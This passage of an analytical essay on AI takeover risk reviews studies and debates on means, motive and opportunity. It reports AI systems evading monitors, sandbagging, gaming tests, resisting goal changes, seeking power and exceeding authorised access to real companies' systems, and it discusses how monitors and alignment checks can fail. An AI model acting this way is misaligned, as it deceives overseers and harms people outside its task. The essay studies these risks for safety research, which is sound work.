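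He does allow for exceptions. A more powerful AI might capture the paperclip-maker and threaten to destroy it, along with every paperclip the captor finds, unless it changes its goal to protecting ecosystems. In return, the captor would maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The paperclip-maker would accept, because that would produce the most paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses such cases to distinguish two versions of the thesis. They refute the strong version, that nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment, but not the weak version, that each pairing is possible in some environment.

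Häggström leaves open one way that great intelligence might lead to good behaviour. Objective moral truths would have to exist, and any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to discover them and be moved by them. The existence of moral truths would not be enough, since an agent could know what is right and not care.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses biology to argue against the thesis. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve an organism's needs, so intelligence and values developed together, and the paper considers a superintelligence with an arbitrary goal such as paperclips highly unrealistic. This is a reasonable argument against arbitrary goals, but it gives less reason to doubt a takeover, because organisms that evolved to survive and flourish often do so at one another's expense.

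*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes the orthogonality thesis as roughly the claim that there is "no intrinsic relationship" between intelligence and final goals, so high intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular goal. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how common each one is. Almost any height can go with almost any weight, yet tall people are usually heavier. Similarly, even if the thesis is true, intelligence and good aims could go together in nearly every system that developers build.

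Training could make more capable systems either more or less likely to have a motive for takeover. A more capable system understands better what its users mean, and developers select for systems that are both skilled and helpful. But training a system to persist at long and difficult tasks may make it both more capable and more willing to break rules. We can't tell which effect is larger by counting possible minds. Carlsmith credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with the comparison that most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, but this is no reason to doubt that a car fresh from the factory will work. The probability of a motive given means depends on how well developers can shape the goals of capable systems, which they have to find out by experiment.

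### Which way the links push

The link from means to access has the best support, at least for work inside companies, because customers and developers already give more work to systems that do it well. It is much less certain that capable systems would get access to weapons. Reasoning about incentives supports the link from good odds to motive well, but only for a system with some ambition that its alternatives don't satisfy. AI systems have proved capable of concealment, though nobody has caught one patiently hiding a plan for takeover. Among the links that make takeover less likely, people commonly correct and restrict visibly misaligned systems. The claim that intelligence rules out a destructive goal has the weakest support of all, although it remains possible that more intelligent systems are less likely to have one.

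The effects that favour safety mostly weaken as means grow. Fear of failure, the appeal of trade, detection and warnings all restrain a system that would probably lose, and restrain a system much less if it could win easily and hide its aims until then. A single average for all systems with the means can conceal this. Suppose that out of 1,000 futures, 400 contain a system that could take over only with luck and 100 contain one that could do it easily. Motive and opportunity might look like this:

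| Means | Futures | Motive | Opportunity given both | Futures with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover possible but risky | 400 | 10% | 10% | 4 |
| Takeover easy | 100 | 50% | 60% | 30 |

All three conditions hold in 34 futures, or 3.4%, close to the 4% we would get if means, motive and opportunity were independent and had probabilities of 50%, 20% and 40%. But nearly nine-tenths of the joint probability comes from the 100 futures in which a takeover would be easy. If Steckler and Kaveh are right about armies and factories, and only 20 of the 500 futures belong in that row, the joint probability falls to about 1.1%. The links between the conditions raise the joint probability most where means are overwhelming. The strongest argument for a low estimate is that such means will be rare, or will arrive late enough for people to learn from weaker systems first.

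## Tests that measure all three conditions in AI systems

Most safety tests measure one property of an AI system at a time. In November 2026, Huang and colleagues published a study that tested 13 language models for a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring. They then ran the models through simulations to see whether a combined score predicted which ones would misbehave.

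### How the score works

Huang and colleagues split their three factors into 13 aspects and measured them with 29 tasks. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ten models from Chinese companies, including five from Alibaba's Qwen family. All are older than the models that attacked Hugging Face in July.

| Factor | Aspects | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, pro-AI bias, sycophancy | 10 |
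| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, cyber capability, capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | 8 |
| Monitoring evasion | Situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion, sabotage | 11 |

A model shows *pro-AI bias* if it favours AI over equally competent humans, and *sycophancy* if it tells users what they want to hear. *Sandbagging* means doing badly on a test on purpose. The researchers measured it by telling a model that a score above a threshold would prevent its release, then checking how far its score fell. To measure self-preservation, they found dilemmas that a model always answered the same way. They then changed the dilemmas so that the model's usual answer threatened its own survival, and counted how often it switched.

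Every task gives a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means more risk. Huang and colleagues averaged the tasks within each aspect and the aspects within each factor, then multiplied the three factors to get a loss-of-control score:

LoC = M × C × E

The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

Monitoring evasion covers only what a model can do or tends to do, while opportunity also depends on the model's surroundings. All 13 models faced the same simulated environments, so the study can't show whether companies give wide access to the models with the worst motives.

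The motive score is also a poor guide to a motive for takeover. One task measures curiosity by how often a model asks a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, which most users would welcome. The highest motive scores were for pro-AI bias and sycophancy, where many models scored around 0.5 or above, but a sycophantic model is too eager to please people, which is very different from wanting to overpower them. Averaging can also hide a serious problem, because a takeover needs only one strong motive. A model that scored 1 for power-seeking and 0 for the other four aspects would get a motive score of 0.2, lower than a model that scored 0.3 for all five.

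### What the simulations tested

Huang and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios and made 20 versions of each, for 400 cases. The scenarios cover four kinds of harmful behaviour: developing abilities beyond what people have authorised, undermining rivals, pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to comply, and working with other agents to get round a restriction. A case counted as a failure only if the agent carried out the harmful behaviour and a monitor, the older model GPT-4.1, failed to catch it.

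GPT-4.1 also judged afterwards whether the harmful act had taken place. Agents running on the same model tend to fail together, so the judge may have missed some of the acts that the monitor missed, which would make the failure rates too low. The judge did have some advantages, because it had information about what kind of behaviour to look for and could inspect the environment itself.

The correlation between the models' scores and their average failure rates was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. With only 13 models, a standard calculation gives a wide 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.95. Even that probably understates the uncertainty, because the calculation treats the five Qwen models as unrelated.

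A harder test was to predict which model would fail in which scenario, using only the three aspects that each scenario involved. The correlation fell to 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation. In the four groups of scenarios, the correlation ranged from 0.51 to 0.64.

These results are useful to developers because short, cheap tests predicted behaviour in longer, more realistic ones. They are much weaker evidence that a real loss of control depends on these three factors, because Huang and colleagues built each scenario by combining one aspect from each factor. An agent that deceives a monitor well in a short test will probably also do so in a scenario designed around deception. The definition of failure also included a conjunction, because it required both a harmful act and an undetected one.

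In the published examples, the instructions also supplied much of the motive. They told one agent that it was the supreme authority over the future of AI, in a scenario that presented alignment as holding back capability. They told another agent, which was analysing malware, to keep a secret copy of the dangerous code, and it did. A high failure rate in these cases mainly shows that a model will follow harmful instructions, and is weak evidence of what it would do without them.

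The score is also not a probability, even of failure in the simulations. Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of cases, but no model scored above 0.17.

The correlation can't show that multiplying is the right way to combine the factors either. Suppose three models score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on every factor, so that those are also their averages. Their products are 0.027, 0.064 and 0.125. The products and averages have a correlation of 0.99, so an outcome that closely tracks one will closely track the other.

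Averaging the three factors and multiplying them give very different answers only when a factor is close to zero. A model that scored 0.9 for both capability and evasion but 0 for motive would have an average of 0.6 and a product of 0. The conjunction argument implies that this model is safe, and a good test of the argument would include several like it. None of the 13 models tested has a similar profile. Their products were all at least 0.06, and a product of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed the smallest of them, so every model scored at least 0.06 on every factor, and probably much more.

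### Do motive and capability rise together?

Huang and colleagues tested three of the Qwen models with and without a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Motive scores were 18–33% higher with reasoning on, rising from 0.29 to 0.39 in one model. Reasoning also generally raised capability, especially autonomy.

This is direct evidence of positive dependence, since one design choice raised two factors. If reasoning raised a model's motive score by 33% and its capability score by 10%, and left evasion unchanged, the overall score would rise by 46%. But pro-AI bias increased most, and a model that favors AI-written text more strongly isn't necessarily more likely to seek power. The sample was also small, with three models from one company.

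Among the strongest models, the overall score depended on more than capability. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally capable, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often, and Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to monitoring evasion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its circumstances well but was much less willing than Gemini 3 Pro to act against its monitors. Across the models, situational awareness averaged 0.71, compared with 0.18 for sandbagging and 0.21 for sabotage.

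Huang and colleagues suggest that the developers' alignment work may explain much of this gap. If so, a forecaster can't infer the probability of motive given means from a trend in capability. A less comforting explanation for part of the gap is that a model with high situational awareness may recognise a sabotage test and behave well because of it.

### Changing one condition at a time

Huang and colleagues tested what happens when a developer changes one condition and leaves the others alone, which comparisons between models can't show. They gave Qwen3.5-27B extra training against the three motive aspects on which it scored above 0.3: self-preservation, pro-AI bias and sycophancy. The failure rate fell from 0.32 to 0.25. Training against all five aspects brought the same reduction, but it lowered the model's average on five general tests from 86.2 to 83.5, compared with 85.7 after the narrower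 training.

The narrower training did not cover power-seeking, but it still prevented more than a fifth of the failures. That would make sense if many of the failures came from an agent following its instructions too readily.

They also told the monitor which kinds of evasion this model was best at. The failure rate fell only slightly, from 0.32 to 0.30. It fell from 0.48 to 0.37 in the scenarios about undermining rivals and from 0.22 to 0.17 in those about groups of agents. Each of the four groups of scenarios contains 100 cases, so these two improvements alone would have lowered the overall rate by about 0.04. It fell by only about 0.02, so failures must have become more common in the other two groups combined. A monitor looking for particular tricks may pay less attention to everything else.

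With the training and the better-informed monitor together, the failure rate was 0.22. If motive and evasion combine by multiplication, each measure should remove its own share of whatever failures remain:

0.32 × (0.25 / 0.32) × (0.30 / 0.32) = 0.234

If their effects simply add up, the prediction is:

0.32 − 0.07 − 0.02 = 0.23

The two predictions differ by fewer than two cases in 400, and rounding in the published figures could account for a larger difference than that. Both are close to the observed 0.22, so the experiment can't distinguish the two rules. Distinguishing them would take stronger measures. If each measure halved the failure rate on its own, multiplication would predict 0.08 for both together and addition would predict zero.

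Huang and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the factors does not establish how motive, capability and evasion interact. The experiment does support the more modest claim that developers can reduce failures by working on one condition without making the model less capable.

### Power-seeking without harmful instructions

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether models had a motive to seek power that their instructions had not given them. Seven leading models each had to administer a Linux computer and carry out ordinary maintenance tasks. They could complete the tasks without seeking power, though extra power would have been useful. A model counted as seeking power if it acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted being shut down beyond what its task required. For example, one task was to create an account that could only read the system's logs. A model that also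 gave itself unlimited administrator rights would be seeking power.

The models did 2,800 tasks under four conditions. Some tasks came with a threat to shut the models down if they passed fewer than 70% of the tests, and some came with a warning that people would review the work for shortcuts. AI judges examined the commands and the models' written reasoning. The judges tended to be too strict, so Azarm and colleagues corrected the results with a human-labelled sample.

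After the correction, the rate of power-seeking ranged from zero to about 5%, depending on the model. Gaming the tests (satisfying their letter but not their purpose) and resisting a change of goal were more pronounced. When Azarm and colleagues explicitly told models to seek power, the judges caught it every time. This shows that the judges can recognize open power-seeking, but not that they would catch a model that was trying to hide it.

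SysAdmin is better evidence than the simulations of Huang and colleagues about what models do on their own initiative, and it favours the sceptic. In the tasks tested, the models rarely showed a spontaneous motive to seek power, even when power would have helped. But each model did 400 of the 2,800 tasks, and even a model that never sought power in 400 independent tasks could have a true rate as high as 0.7%. The tasks weren't independent, because each model did ten of them in a single conversation, so the upper limit is higher than 0.7%.

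Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring motive, that is, whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. When companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training made the model safer or only taught it to do well on the benchmarks.

### Anthropic's case that the risk is low

A developer can examine more than benchmark scores, including how it trained a model and what the model does inside the company. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic used such evidence to assess two models, Mythos 5 and an internal model it calls Model 2. The report's part on misalignment consists of eight claims.

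The first claim is about means: "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities." These are abilities that would let a model undermine the company's oversight without getting caught. The next five claims cover motive and the safeguards that limit opportunity, treating three kinds of misalignment separately.

| Misalignment | How likely or harmful it is | Would safeguards prevent or limit a catastrophe? |
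|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist in a severe form | Somewhat likely |

The last two claims are that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, and that there is little risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model.

Misalignment can be *pervasive*, appearing across a wide range of situations, or *context-dependent*, appearing only in particular ones, such as when a model works on a certain kind of code. Tests are more likely to miss the second kind. If a pervasively misaligned model misbehaves in one conversation in 100, its developer is almost certain to see at least one example in 1,000 test conversations. If a model misbehaves in only one conversation in 10,000, the same test has less than a 10% chance of revealing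 it, but the model would still misbehave about 100 times over a million real conversations.

Context-dependent misalignment is easier to miss but easier to contain, because most copies of the model behave well at any given moment. Pervasive misalignment that escaped detection would be worse, since nearly every copy would share the motive. This may explain why Anthropic is very confident that severe pervasive misalignment doesn't exist but only moderately confident that its safeguards would cope if it did. Its case against this kind of misalignment therefore depends mostly on showing that the models lack a motive.

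### Are the lines of evidence independent?

Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that severe pervasive misalignment is absent: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained these models, and the results of its alignment assessment. It rates such misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each reason alone, and as "very unlikely" overall. The additional confidence comes from combining the four reasons, so it depends on how independent they are.

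Suppose a model has a 10% chance of severe hidden misalignment before it undergoes four checks. A model without the problem always passes them, while a model with it passes each check half the time. If the checks go wrong independently, a misaligned model passes all four only one time in 16, so passing all four lowers the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 0.7%. But if the checks all go wrong for the same reason, a misaligned model that passes one will pass the rest. Passing all four then lowers the chance only to about 5.3%, the same as passing a single check.

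An ability to hide bad aims would be a common cause of this kind, because it could make earlier models look safe, spoil the alignment assessment and help a model get past the safeguards. Much of the rest of the argument therefore depends on the claim about covert capabilities. The limitations Anthropic lists include that covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes and that its models might detect tests more often than it believes.

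The experiments that deliberately train a model to misbehave are less exposed to this problem, because the researchers know what is wrong with the model and can see whether their tests find it. But they can't be sure that accidental misalignment would look the same. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but a favourable verdict would add little if the worry is that Claude models conceal their aims.

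Later events showed that a search can miss incidents even when no model is hiding them. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had overlooked a set of records that contained a fourth incident, from January. The company came across those records in August while gathering material for METR. In all four cases, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

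Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is much better evidence than the July search gave, though four incidents is a small number to check a method against. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

Anthropic also published more evidence about known misalignment after it had rated the expected harm from it as low. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*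 (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs (21%) and that its actions affected real people and organisations. Anthropic published the assessment on 23 October, more than two months after the low rating.

The 21% isn't directly comparable with SysAdmin's 5% or less, because the models, tasks and definitions differ. But it does show that misbehaviour can be much more common in a difficult hacking task with the safeguards off than in routine office work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" by August because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

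Outside reviewers could in principle supply the independence that a company's own evidence lacks. On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after the company's feedback but kept its conclusions. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they have no way to discover an incident that Anthropic missed.

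METR had much deeper access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which draws on extensive non-public data and covers the risks of using AI to automate AI research. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. That threshold concerns how much AI speeds up AI development, so the finding is relevant to how soon a system might have the means for a takeover but does not change the claims about motive.

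## Published estimates and the multiple-stage fallacy

Forecasters often estimate the risk of AI takeover by dividing the path to takeover into stages and multiplying the stages' probabilities. Critics object that this method can make almost anything look unlikely. Much of the argument has been about Carlsmith's 2021 report, which put the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%.

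### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith estimated the probability that an *existential catastrophe* would occur by 2070. The term means roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. His argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. In the table, "powerful planners" means these systems, and each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

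| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far | Conditions involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building powerful planners is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | Means |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Means, opportunity |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | Motive, opportunity |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | All three |
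| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | Means, opportunity |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | None |

The last premise is a judgement about values. Without it, the estimate is a 5.4% chance of the takeover itself.

The premises follow the order of events, so they don't match means, motive and opportunity one to one. Means matter at the start, when someone builds a powerful system, and again near the end, when the system has to overcome any remaining opposition. Opportunity depends first on people's decisions to deploy the system and later on their failure to contain it.

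Carlsmith avoids counting this overlap twice by estimating each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. For example, people's response to warnings affects both the fourth premise and the fifth, but he counts different responses in each. Part of the 35% chance that AI never does $1 trillion of damage comes from people learning from smaller failures. If the damage does happen, they have already failed to learn enough from those failures, and Carlsmith thinks that "things are looking dire" by then. He still gives them a 60% chance of stopping the disaster, because $1 trillion is only about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas.

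He found the alignment premise harder to judge. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any situation, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and its developers can limit its abilities and surroundings. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many problems, unless a system was actively hiding them. So he put this premise at 40%.

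Carlsmith had little confidence in the exact figures. His low and high guesses for each premise gave results from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The match is weak confirmation, because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent between the versions.

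In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He published the new total without revising the six probabilities.

### After the first premises come true

Companies now build and sell AI agents that plan, and the incentive to do so is obvious. The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided up work and looked for ways around their restrictions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. One could still argue about whether today's systems fully meet Carlsmith's definition, but 65% and 80% are clearly out of date. Setting both to 100% and leaving the rest alone gives:

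0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.099

The estimate nearly doubles, to about 10%, without any new evidence about the goals of AI systems or their ability to defeat an army. It matches Carlsmith's 2022 figure only by coincidence, since he revised his estimate before anyone could treat the first two premises as settled.

The other four probabilities may need to change, even though Carlsmith had already assumed the first two premises when he chose them. People have since learned when and how those premises came true, and both are relevant to the remaining four.

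The timing matters most. Carlsmith gave alignment a fairly good chance partly because 50 years is a long time to make progress on it. If powerful planners arrive more than 40 years before his 2070 deadline, researchers will have much less time to prepare. The systems will also be in use for decades before the deadline, which leaves more time for one of them to cause $1 trillion of damage.

Other evidence could lower the remaining figures. Researchers can now experiment on real planning agents. The models in the SysAdmin study rarely sought power without being told to. Early failures have also given developers a chance to correct their methods before the systems become more capable.

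Suppose two forecasters both accept that the first two premises are true. One decides that the bad news outweighs the good and raises the third, fourth and fifth premises to 55%, 75% and 50%, which gives about 20%. The other finds the good news more persuasive and chooses 30%, 55% and 30%, which gives about 5%, the figure Carlsmith started with. The 10% is therefore only a starting point for a new estimate.

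### Yudkowsky's three charges

The *multiple-stage fallacy* is Yudkowsky's name for making an event look improbable by dividing it into stages and multiplying poorly judged probabilities. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each, for a combined chance of about 1.6%.

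By the time Yudkowsky wrote about it in early 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. The remaining two stages at 50% each would have left him a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 74%, and he won the nomination.

Yudkowsky's most important criticism is that people fail to condition on the earlier stages. Someone estimating Trump's chances at the fifth stage has to assume that he has already passed the first four, in which case he is probably a much stronger candidate than he seemed in August 2015. Yudkowsky argues that even people who know this change their minds less when they imagine a surprising event than they would if it happened.

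Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was an exceptional candidate who would pass each stage 90% of the time, and that otherwise he would pass each about 46% of the time. His overall chance of passing any one stage is then about 50%, the same as in Silver's estimate. But his chance of passing all six is about 6%, nearly four times Silver's figure. Once he has passed four stages, his chance of passing the last two is nearly 60%, rather than 25%.

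Yudkowsky also warns that people overlook alternative paths. If a candidate can win without passing one of the listed stages, multiplying by that stage's probability makes the result too low. He didn't think this mistake had much effect on Silver's forecast, but he had often seen it elsewhere.

Yudkowsky's remaining objection is that people prefer middling probabilities. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and someone divides it into ten equally likely stages. Each stage would need a probability of about 97.8%. Many people would find that overconfident and choose something like 80%, which would make the product only 11%. Adding more stages would lower it further, which is tempting for anyone who already wants a low answer. He thinks people who have read a lot about overconfidence are especially likely to make this mistake.

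Silver's forecast illustrates these errors well but is weak evidence that they are common. Events with a 2% probability happen one time in 50, so one surprising nomination doesn't refute a forecast. Poor conditioning also doesn't account for the whole gap between 25% and 74%, because the markets had seen months of polls and primaries that Silver couldn't have. Yudkowsky himself allows that a low estimate in 2015 might have been reasonable.

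### What the charges leave standing

The chain rule holds for any number of stages, so none of these criticisms casts doubt on it. Poor conditioning and middling probabilities are faults in the inputs. Overlooking an alternative path is a different mistake, because the product can accurately estimate the probability of one path and still underestimate the probability of the event.

Yudkowsky's other example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy.

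In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that he had conditioned every probability on the earlier stages going well. For example, his probability that the cryonics company would go out of business assumed that society hadn't collapsed. He had also considered other paths, such as repairing the frozen body instead of scanning the brain, but gave repair less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals used in freezing are so toxic. He wasn't looking for a low answer, since he had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up, and he says he wanted cryonics to work.

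Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough, and a comment on Yudkowsky's post shows how this could have affected Kaufman's estimate. His figures implied only about a 3% chance that a person's freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, one likely explanation is that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival more likely. Going back through about 30 stages to allow for such explanations would be daunting.

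Kaufman's best evidence for the method comes from business. Companies often estimate how many people who see an advertisement will visit the website, how many visitors will put something in a basket, and how many of those will pay. According to Kaufman, multiplying these rates works much better than guessing the final figure directly. But a company can measure each rate among the customers who reached that stage, so each rate is already conditional on the earlier stages. Forecasters can't do this for the fifth stage of an AI takeover, because they have no record of AI systems that reached it.

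Carlsmith points out that compressing an argument into very few premises, or estimating the conclusion directly, has its own risk, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong. Some events do require many things to happen. His example is a prediction that a shark will eat you on New Year's Day while lightning strikes you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone who judged that prediction as a whole, by its vividness, would do worse than someone who considered its parts.

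A staged estimate can also come out high. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, went through Carlsmith's three-premise version with probabilities of his own:

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Building powerful planners is possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| Alignment is much harder than building misaligned systems that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
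| Misaligned systems disempower humanity catastrophically | 20% | 95% |
| All three | about 5% | 77% |

Both columns have the same structure, so the number of stages can't explain why one answer is about 17 times the other. Most of the gap comes from the second and third premises. Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, expects that a sufficiently intelligent system could find a way to defeat everyone else, and that people would respond poorly to warnings. A different method of calculation wouldn't settle these disagreements about AI and governments.

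Soares still thinks the method biases Carlsmith's answer. Carlsmith treats catastrophe as requiring many failures, so people survive if any one stage goes well. Soares thinks survival may instead require many things to go well. He suggests writing out both arguments and trying to reconcile them.

Suppose a forecaster lists three things that a takeover requires, gives each a 50% probability, and multiplies them to get 12.5%. She then lists three things that avoiding a takeover requires, also at 50% each, and gets 12.5% again. One of the two outcomes must happen, so her answers should add up to 100%, but they add up to 25%. Either her probabilities are too low or some of the things she listed aren't required.

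In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith doubts that survival requires so much. He thinks humanity would have some chance of surviving even if very capable AI arrived within 20 years, and that a field that wasn't very competent might still solve an easy version of the alignment problem. He also suggests making whatever connects the stages a separate premise. In Trump's case, a forecaster could ask how likely it was that he was a really effective campaigner, then estimate his chances with and without that skill. For AI, the connecting factors Carlsmith proposes include very rapid progress and generally incompetent governments.

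Carlsmith agrees that his product is a lower bound because it omits alternative paths. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong commercial incentive. He would add a percentage point or two to his 5% for such cases, and he told Soares that he didn't think they accounted for anything close to half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If he is right, overlooked paths of this kind could not double his estimate, whereas poor conditioning could raise it much more.

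### A dispute over 2.6%

Ten years after Yudkowsky named the fallacy, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* started a similar argument. The reviewer, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, listed five ways humanity might escape disaster and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had failed. Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, replied at length.

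The first column of figures below shows the blogger's chances of escape, and the second shows the risk that remains after each stage. The last two columns show the effect of lowering two of his figures.

| Way of escaping | His estimate | Risk left | Lower estimates | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training is enough to align them | 70% | 27% | 70% | 27% |
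| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 8.1% | 50% | 13.5% |
| People see a near miss and shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% | 40% | 8.1% |
| The AI can't defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% | 20% | 6.5% |

Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, saying that he had conditioned explicitly on the earlier failures. He also argued that AI differs from Trump's nomination, because a candidate who has won three stages will very probably win the rest, whereas a misaligned AI that nobody has caught might still fail to kill everyone. He took the number of controversial steps as a reason for scepticism, noting that five stages lead to disaster only 59% of the time even if each has a 90% chance of going wrong.

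Harms accepts that reasoning in stages can be sound but argues that Bentham's Bulldog made all three of the mistakes Yudkowsky describes. He says that telling yourself you are conditioning on earlier stages doesn't mean you have done it well enough. He objects in particular to taking an "outside view" of each stage, which means judging it by general experience without a detailed picture of the world in which it happens. A stage in the middle of the argument belongs to a very particular world, so general experience is of little use in judging it.

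His example reverses the usual bias, in which dividing a disaster into stages can make it look unlikely. Suppose someone divides survival into stages instead, giving humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years only because 99% sounds reasonable for a year like 2093. The probability that AI kills everyone within the century is then 63%.

Harms also lists routes to disaster outside the five stages. One power-hungry system could threaten everyone with a weapon even if nearly all other systems were aligned, and AI could displace people gradually without an open attack. Bentham's Bulldog had separately put the risk from people misusing AI at 8%, about three times his estimate for misalignment.

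The 59% figure is arithmetically correct, but it isn't a reason to think that any stage has only a 90% chance of going wrong. Poor conditioning is the most damaging criticism, because the blogger's figures hardly change after earlier safeguards fail. He gives ordinary training a 70% chance of aligning AI. If that fails, alignment is harder than he expected, yet he also gives the more advanced methods a 70% chance. Lowering that second figure to 50%, and the chance of a successful shutdown from 60% to 40%, raises the estimated risk from 2.6% to 6.5%.

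One could resist these changes because researchers would work harder on alignment once they knew that ordinary training had failed, and because a badly misaligned AI might be easier to catch. But a forecaster has to make that case for each stage. Even on his own estimate, Bentham's Bulldog considers the situation dire and wants the world to do far more about it, so this dispute concerns method much more than whether the risk deserves attention.

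### How Bates reached 1.6%

Bates gives a different version of the argument about stages in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation. He argues that people overestimate the risk because they reason badly about uncertain probabilities. He borrowed his method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who used it to explain why astronomers see no alien civilisations.

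Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as full or marginal experts. He asked six questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises, all on the assumption that someone invents AI with general human-level abilities. The average answers were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%.

He then built 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, a computer picked one person's answer to the first question, another person's answer to the second, and so on, and multiplied the six. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. Bates summarised them with their *geometric mean* (the 5,000th root of their product), which was 1.6%.

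Most of the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from using a geometric mean instead of an ordinary average. When the answers are picked independently, the ordinary average of the artificial forecasts must be close to the product of the average answers, 18.7%. The geometric mean is much lower because very small numbers pull it down.

The ordinary average gives the right probability of a catastrophe. Suppose there is an even chance that the risk is 50% or 0.1%. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, 500 have the high risk, and 250 of those end in catastrophe. The other 500 add an expected 0.5 catastrophes. The overall probability is about 25%, while the geometric mean of 50% and 0.1% is only 2.2%.

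Bates acknowledges that people could dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds, and says the spread of results matters more than any average. The 1.6% is not the probability of a catastrophe, but the spread is useful for planning. If the risk is probably either very low or very high, it is worth spending money to find out which.

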